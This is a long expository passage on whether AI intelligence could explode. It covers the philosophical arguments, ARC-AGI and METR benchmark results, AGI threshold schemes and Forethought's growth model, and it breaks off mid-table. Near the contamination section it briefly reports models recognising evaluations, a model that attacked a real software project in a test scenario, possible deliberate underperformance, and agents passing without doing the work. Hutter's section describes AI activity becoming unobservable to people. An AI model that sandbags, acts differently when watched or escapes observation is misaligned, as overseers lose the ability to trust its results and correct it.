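Developers can sometimes work around a weakness. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, divides intelligence into ten broad abilities and describes AI systems as "jagged", meaning strong in some and weak in others. It gives the example of a model that can't form lasting memories and searches a store of documents instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create an illusion of generality. But for the loop, a workaround is as good as an ability if it leads to a better AI system.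 A weakness matters only when it holds up the whole process, as when a machine writes excellent code but can't tell which experiment is worth running.

Uneven abilities could also hide the start of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI combines 59 tests into one index of capability and warns that a highly specialised model may score low on it even if it is very capable in its own domain. A company could build a model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at most other things. That model might have more of the self-amplifying capacity than any other system and still look unremarkable to someone who watched only the index.

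## Can intelligence in this sense grow far beyond the human level?

Chalmers proves that a self-amplifying capacity would explode, but not that general problem-solving is such a capacity. That doesn't follow from the working definition either, which, unlike Good's, doesn't imply that a more intelligent machine is a better designer. Under one measure of intelligence, the working definition even seems to rule out an explosion.

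### A score that cannot exceed 1

Every score in Legg and Hutter's formula lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI has the highest. At face value, as Hutter admits, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He gives the example of a world that contains only tic-tac-toe, where a player with a perfect strategy can't become more intelligent, however fast its computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but no practical computer could carry it out. Chess players can therefore keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

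Suppose the perfect chess program scores 1, and real programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Hutter points out that converting each score I to 1 ÷ (1 − I) would give 10, 100 and 1,000, and that the new score would go to infinity as play approached perfection. He finds the original scale more plausible, because the program that scores 0.999 on it is only slightly better than the one that scores 0.99.

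Chalmers concedes that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithm of the first, on which it doesn't. A score that doubles every generation goes from 1 to 1,024 in ten generations, while its base-2 logarithm goes from 0 to 10. He therefore limits his claim to measures that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence and on which some fixed multiple of the human score, such as 100 times, would count as superintelligence. But few people have any intuition about what 100 times a person's intelligence would be.

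A small gain near the top of a bounded scale can also matter a great deal. Suppose a machine has to get 1,000 steps right in a row and can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time.

The upper limit on intelligence would prevent an explosion only if people were already close to it. Hutter can't rule that out, but he doubts it. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with us. Chalmers likewise thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to find without AI, supports their view, at least for mathematics.

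### Outperforming people at named tasks

Rescaling changes how fast a number grows, but not which of two systems is better at a task. Forecasters can therefore drop the number and say which tasks machines will do better than any person, by what date and at what cost. For example, they might predict that an AI system will find in a week a training method that no human team could find in ten years. That prediction is true or false whatever the scale for intelligence. But without the number, forecasters can't say how many times more intelligent than us a machine is, so they can no longer use Chalmers's comparison with the mouse.

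Yudkowsky suggests a partial replacement in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. By analogy, a machine would be far beyond us if we couldn't recognise its plans as solutions until we saw them work. This describes a large gap without measuring it. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as we do, so a gap of this kind can reflect knowledge as well as intelligence.

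### Is there a general ability to raise?

Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published two years before his definition of intelligence, argues that a brain's intelligence depends on its body, its culture and the particular problems it has to solve. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a person's for being human. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use its eight limbs, because it is adapted to hands that grasp and eyes in a moving head. He also wrote that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to civilisation. He concluded that engineers can't keep making a machine more intelligent by improving its "brain" alone, any more than a factory can keep raising its output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

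Chollet also cited the No Free Lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky, like Legg and Hutter, answered that the theorem doesn't apply to a world as full of patterns as ours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly called the theorem trivial.

Yudkowsky then compared four ways of predicting coin tosses, from the least general to the most:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for coins with that bias.
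- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50% and can learn any fixed bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 67%.
- A person can also notice that "heads, tails, tails" keeps repeating, and then predict every toss. Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads and never see the pattern.
- Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that favours simpler explanations, would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can produce. No ordinary computer can carry it out.

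Each of these methods handles more of the patterns found in our world than the one before, though none succeeds in every possible world. The working definition requires only this kind of breadth, so Chollet's argument doesn't show that there is no broad problem-solving ability to increase.

His examples about bodies and culture are also weaker than they look. Yudkowsky points out that people can drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for this. People could probably also learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console. The octopus example shows that a system needs some experience to master a new body, but not whether that takes days or decades.

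AI systems have also become broader since 2017, when Chollet could describe them as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go. By 2026 a single model could write programs, do mathematics and operate a computer, though not equally well. Chollet has since called the first version of his ARC puzzles the most basic possible test of adapting to unfamiliar problems. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that systems that failed it had almost no such ability, while those that passed had at least some.

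### One mind against a civilisation

Chollet also argued that people's surroundings must limit what their intelligence can achieve, since those with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its major outstanding problems. He expected civilisation as a whole to develop superhuman AI over centuries, and thought that such an AI could no more design its own successor than a single person could. In his view, civilisation was already improving itself, and its scientific progress was roughly linear.

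Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little from one another to reveal the limits of intelligence. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean people can't. One mind can also beat a crowd, as Kasparov did in a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. And after playing against itself for three days, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about Go.

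AlphaGo Zero is an imperfect precedent for AI research because it knew the exact rules of the game and could play enormous numbers of games very quickly, which AI research rarely allows. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet's description of how science had recently progressed. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single machine, but he offered little evidence for this.

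Chollet's "centuries" for outstanding problems looks far too long now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But AI development still resembles the collective process he described. A 2026 account of OpenAI's research, discussed by Willison, reports that the company's researchers use coding agents daily. Such agents speed up research, but the researchers also depend on chip factories, power stations and one another. Their use of agents shows that AI can contribute to the loop, but not that its gains will keep growing.

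### The argument from P ≠ NP

A computer can sometimes check an answer far more easily than it can find one. Suppose a school has a long list of rules about which classes can meet at the same time. Checking a finished timetable against the rules is quick, but finding one that satisfies them all may take an enormous search. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P for those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no quick method exists for the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete.

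The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, disputed Chalmers's argument that AI would soon lead to AI+. Chalmers had assumed that engineers would build AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott argued that no such method exists unless P = NP. In his formal version, each improved program had to quickly solve every problem of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grew with each improvement. A method that could keep producing such programs would amount to a quick way of solving the whole class.

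Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted that P probably doesn't equal NP, but replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't need McDermott's kind of method. They argued that it needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all these problems quickly either. McDermott agreed with their reply but had other objections, including that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension would be enough to get from AI to AI+, and he expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods after that.

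P ≠ NP limits what a machine can achieve with computing power alone. If it has to make a series of yes-or-no choices and can only try every combination, a million times more computing power lets it handle just 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. To do better, it has to find shortcuts for the particular problems it faces. P ≠ NP allows such shortcuts, but a machine may not keep finding them.

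### When each gain is smaller than the last

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to finding a self-amplifying capacity. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this pattern with a constant gain of 10% and with a gain of 10% divided by the generation number, which shrinks more slowly than in Chalmers's example. All three start from a score of 100.

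| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 100 | about 1.4 million | 121.4 | 167 |

If the gains halve each time, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. In the last column, it never levels off but takes more than 600 generations to double. A forecaster therefore can't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen just by showing that improvement can continue forever.

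The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, thought that later generations of AI might even be less intelligent than earlier ones. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The AI could solve a problem twice as hard as the team could, so its successor would be about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team.

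This calculation assumes that the team could design only its own equal, but in Naam's example it had already designed an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, as Naam assumes, that took 4 units of work. The AI could do 8 units in the same time, enough to design a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8, the square root of 8. The next two generations would reach 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would level off at 4. If each generation could build on the last one's work instead of starting again, there would be no limit, but intelligence would rise by a roughly constant amount each time. Squared difficulty would therefore prevent an explosion in this example, though it wouldn't make successors less intelligent than their designers.

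Chalmers thinks that a 10% gain in ability might well lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%. He sees the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. He also points out that when every small change would make a system worse, designers can avoid getting stuck by jumping to a promising design that is quite different.

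He adds that speed could make up for some of the lost gains. In his reply to commentators, he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. But the project spent much of that time building factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone couldn't have built them in a second.

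### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Chalmers wrote that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it. Thorstad focuses on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, then asks why their intelligence should keep growing so fast.

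He argues that the example of Turing comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will remain proportionate through many generations. Turing's machines also couldn't design anything, so they aren't an example of better designers building better designers. Both criticisms are convincing. The second matters less now that some AI systems help to design their successors, but nobody has yet observed such systems through a long series of generations.

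Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. A model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Research also usually becomes harder, because people make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research in the United States produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.

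The number of transistors on a chip nevertheless kept doubling about every two years over that period, because the industry spent far more on research. An intelligence explosion would need a similar increase in effort, which AI might provide, since better AI means more or better researchers. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problems, so new researchers will face it too. That is true, but they can still make faster progress if their numbers and abilities grow quickly enough. Whether they will grow that quickly is an empirical question that the definition of intelligence doesn't help to answer.

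Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power used to achieve it. A modern chip has about 33 million times as many transistors as one from 1972, but few people would say computers are 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

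This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as much as their opponent. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo, while the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each time. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, so linear growth in Elo doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though Thorstad and Pigliucci are right that growth in computing power doesn't prove one.

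Thorstad suggests that AI algorithms may already be close to the best possible. The rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues recently estimated make that unlikely for now. His more general point still holds, because a few years of rapid progress can't show that it will continue through many more generations.

### How fast the loop could run

Even if returns don't diminish, one slow step can limit the whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can become faster and one-tenth can't. However fast the nine-tenths becomes, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. He expects similar bottlenecks in mining materials, building factories and generating power.

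In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would have some effect. He guessed that if human AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50-fold, as it would if about 2% of the work stayed at its old speed. The size of the bottleneck matters more than its existence, because even a 50-fold speedup would fit ten years of research into about ten weeks.

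Adding researchers may also bring diminishing returns. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, one participant argued that copying an excellent digital researcher should increase output almost in proportion, because every copy would be as good as the original, while a growing company has to hire weaker candidates. Another agreed about the first few copies but expected diminishing returns after that. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes the more pessimistic view, predicting that AI models will become central to their own development but that adding more agents and computing power will bring more waste and repetition.

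Ord shows mathematically that if each cycle of the loop takes a fixed time, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however quickly the gains grow. It can in the model if the cycle time shrinks towards zero fast enough, even when every gain is the same size. In reality there is presumably a minimum time needed to build and train a new system, and Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

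Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. The models could still be accurate over a large range, and capability might level off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point. An upper limit therefore weakens the forecast only if it is low. Bottlenecks and slow loops would mainly delay an explosion, although enough of them could turn it into ordinary progress.

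### What observers would notice

Hutter also raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone being able to observe all of it. He considers how two kinds of explosion would look to people who take no part in them. In an inward explosion, AI systems turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. People could record the systems' activity and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall increasingly behind. The systems would also have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. In an outward explosion, AI systems turn more and more matter into computers, and people have to compete with them for resources or flee. Hutter concludes that outsiders would lose track of the machines' intelligence in both cases.

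The AI systems might not notice either, since programs in a simulated world can't tell when everything in that world speeds up equally. But Chalmers expects some processes to stay at their old speed, which would give the systems something to compare themselves with, and he thinks they could recognise the difference made by better algorithms. He also expects even an inward explosion to affect the outside world, although he agrees that people probably couldn't observe the whole process.

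Hutter's argument concerns the evidence for an explosion, not whether one can happen. It is less of a problem for forecasts about named tasks, because people can check a result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without following the thinking behind it. They could go on checking proofs and testing programs long after they had lost track of how machines produced them. They would find it much harder to judge a machine's choice of research topics, because they might have to wait years to learn whether it had chosen well.

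## How is problem-solving in unfamiliar environments measured in current AI systems?

No test can cover every environment, so testers take a sample and try to make sure nobody could have prepared for it. They keep the problems secret until the test begins. Some leave out the instructions, so a system has to learn the rules by acting. Testers also avoid problems that reward prior knowledge, because a system that has seen something similar may only be remembering.

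The ARC-AGI tests use all of these methods. They grew out of the puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 with his definition of intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, publishes some problems for practice and withholds the rest.

Keeping test games secret doesn't show how a system would perform in other kinds of environment. If a system solves 55 out of 55 hidden games, it probably fails fewer than about 1 in 18 games of that kind, because with a higher failure rate it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. But this estimate applies only to games that the same designers might have made, so it can't be used as a failure rate for tasks in a laboratory or on a motorway.

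### A puzzle and a game

One puzzle from the first ARC set shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. In the first pair, six green squares form a slanting loop around two black squares, which turn yellow. Other pairs include green shapes with gaps, and the black squares inside these stay black. The rule is to turn yellow any black squares that the green squares enclose. The test-taker then gets a new, larger grid and has to produce the finished version exactly.

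A computer can easily carry out this rule. It starts at the edge of the grid, marks every black square it can reach by moving up, down, left or right without crossing green, and turns the remaining black squares yellow. Finding the rule is harder, because "Colour any black square that has green on its left and right" also fits the first pair, and only the shapes with gaps rule it out. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that searches for such rules using several AI agents. They separately write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another agent inspects and revises their answers.

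ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with games. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player is given no rules or goal, so has to try actions, see what changes and work out what counts as winning.

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played it with tools for running code. GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, to catch mistakes in its understanding of the game.

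The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player needs compared with people. At launch, according to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize squared the ratio of human actions to the player's actions to penalise brute force. A system that needed 100 actions where a person needed 10 would therefore get 1% for that level instead of 10%.

### Scores and costs in late 2026

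ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games. Every game was solved, though not necessarily by everyone who tried it. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but this let one lucky run set the standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The new baseline is easier to match, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

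The change can explain only a small part of what happened next. Every leading AI model scored below 1% in March 2026, and the best verified score in July was only 7.78%. The table gives later results on hidden games. ARC Prize published those for GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the others in December.

| Model | Standard software | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
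| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The columns differ only in the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's version also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, found an even larger effect on the published games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on them, but reached 95.35% with software that made it write each game's rules as a program and test them. Part of that gain came from rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better result.

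A forecaster has to say whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its software. Including the software makes more sense for forecasting a loop of self-improvement, since AI companies use whatever combination works best. Running each model with the same standard software is better for comparing one company's model with another's.

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each they completed, so the model cost about 19 times as much per game as a successful person. Using the standard software, the model scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off, but 62.7% for only $26,098 at the maximum reasoning setting, presumably because it wasted fewer moves.

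The model did better than people by Chollet's standard, which counts experience instead of money. At the maximum setting, with its memory features on, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. But this count includes only actions taken during the game, so it excludes what the model learned in training and what people learned earlier in life.

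AI systems now solve most of the older puzzles too. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of static grids from 2025, includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. In mid-2025 the best model on one ARC Prize list, Claude Opus 4, solved 8.6% at $1.93 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a freely available model, four small graphics processors and twelve hours of computing. Renting such hardware for that long costs a few tens of dollars, or well under a dollar a puzzle.

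### How long the task takes a person

While ARC puzzles are deliberately unlike work, METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

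For example, an agent's odds of success might be inversely proportional to the time a human needs for the task. If its 50% horizon is four hours, its odds are even on a four-hour task, 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the agent usually works for much less time. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

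Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 Cotra's central guess was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

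METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons double every four months, which would multiply them by eight each year, and that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

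### How far to trust the time horizons

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%.

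Horizon estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the results. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains, so a steady doubling time doesn't show that ability is growing steadily.

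A more basic weakness is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the results of most of them. The professionals whose work sets the human times also start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours and an experienced colleague might finish much faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

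Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of what METR would measure are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. Naam converted another capability index into METR's units to get these estimates, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but gaps this large are hard to explain by conversion errors alone, and they fit METR's warning about messy work. A model with a 16-hour horizon can therefore probably do far less than two days of a researcher's job.

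### Contamination, saturation and tests that look like tests

Keeping the answers secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on 75% of the published training puzzles before it scored 87.5% on hidden ones. ARC Prize later found a subtler sign of exposure in a Google model. ARC files represent each colour by a number, and the model used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. It had presumably learned them from ARC material in its training data. This makes the puzzles less unfamiliar than their designers intended, even though it doesn't give the model the answers.

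Designers can also make a test easier than they realise. When ARC Prize previewed its interactive games, it found that a program could beat some of them by trying actions at random.

A test is saturated when the best systems score too high for the results to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-2 became saturated in less than two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, though the 99.9% score was achieved with the developer's memory features. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

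Harder tests take longer to build. In January, METR (2026) raised its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within four months it warned that the set was too easy. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. If horizons double every four months, the human time testers pay for per task would have to double at the same rate to keep up.

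Models can also recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. This result can't show whether the models would behave as well in a situation they judged to be real.

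This problem affects measurements of ability less than measurements of behaviour. A model that recognises a test might do worse than it could, perhaps to avoid the consequences of a high score. But its score is still a lower bound on its ability, provided that it didn't cheat. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for agents that passed without doing the work.

### What an average hides

Driverless cars show how an AI system performs outside a test, in whatever conditions it meets on the road. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but it covers a very long distance and a serious outcome.

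In November, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents wouldn't add to its crash statistics.

A system can have an excellent average even if it is bad at something rare. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, only one of them at a freeway closure. If driverless cars had 10 at closures and 170 elsewhere over the same distance, they would have 82% fewer crashes overall but ten times as many at closures. These crash counts are invented, and Waymo's cars may be nowhere near that bad at closures, but we can't tell from the 82% figure.

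Driving many miles helps measure only events that are common enough to count. Americans have a little over one road death for every 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, that would be fairly weak evidence about how much safer they are. The cars also share software, so if one mishandles a situation, all of them may, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes.

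Likewise, if a company ran a million copies of one agent to do AI research, the copies might all misread the same rare but important result.

### Where to put the threshold

Scores on particular tests don't determine when a machine counts as generally intelligent, so researchers have proposed thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023). It rates what systems can do and doesn't require consciousness. The levels compare a system with skilled adults:

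- "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- "Expert" means at least as good as the 90th percentile.
- "Virtuoso" means at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

The scheme rates breadth separately from performance, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. In 2023 it placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level. It excludes physical skills and doesn't specify which tasks a general system must perform. Its top level combines Chalmers's AI+ and AI++, because a system can't outperform more than 100% of people. IQ is unsuitable for machines far more intelligent than people for the same reason.

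Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) specify the tasks more precisely. They compare an AI system with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. The breakdown shows where a system is weak. But the equal weights are a choice, and a system could score 90% with no lasting memory, which might or might not stop it from doing research. The scale also ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure an intelligence explosion.

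Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and helped devise the universal intelligence measure, now uses the term "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2025, Legg suggested testing it in two stages. The system would first have to pass a broad set of tasks at the level of an ordinary person. Teams would then spend a month or more searching for any such task it failed, and could examine how it worked. If they found none, Legg would accept that the system had reached the threshold.

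Having determined opponents search for failures reveals rare ones better than an average score does, and developers can't train on a test that nobody has written yet. But minimal AGI deliberately leaves out exceptional abilities, and most people can't do AI research, so a system could pass Legg's test without being able to design its successor. It could also fail on an everyday task, such as following a diagram, and still be the best AI researcher in the world.

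## What do current forecasts measure in place of intelligence?

METR (2026) spent ten working days testing Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. METR tried to determine whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development, but not how intelligent the model was.

The most detailed forecasts of 2025 and 2026 replace intelligence with the ability to do AI research. They estimate when AI will have this ability, how much faster the research will then go, and whether the gains will keep growing. In Chalmers's terms, forecasters treat this ability as the self-amplifying capacity, and they expect expertise in other fields to follow from it. None of their variables or milestones refers to consciousness.

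### What grows in Forethought's model

The research organisation Forethought studies a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software while the supply of computer chips stays the same. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their model when AI can fully automate AI research. They define this as the point where a company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking as before.

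Three quantities then drive the model:

- **Software** includes algorithms, training data and every other source of progress in AI except additional computing power.
- **Cognitive labour** is the research effort that AI systems supply. It rises in proportion to the level of software.
- **Computing power for experiments** stays constant.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, software doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. If the researchers become cleverer or faster instead, the improvement counts as the number of extra copies that would have sped up research by the same amount. This measure doesn't depend on whether a data centre full of fast, average researchers is more intelligent than one genius. But a thousandfold rise in "software" could then mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, so the model alone can't show that anything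 has reached AI++.

Davidson and Houlden use a separate estimate to fill that gap. They suggest that six years of progress at recent rates could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Each would be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a typical one. This ability estimate relies on one researcher's guess about how computing power translates into ability and is much less secure than the count of copies.

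### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the returns to software research. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software doubles r times.

Suppose r is 1.2. To make software twice as good, AI researchers must multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets AI supply effort twice as fast, so the next one takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long.

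If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.69, times as much work as the last. Effort only doubles, so the next doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, the work and the effort both double, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
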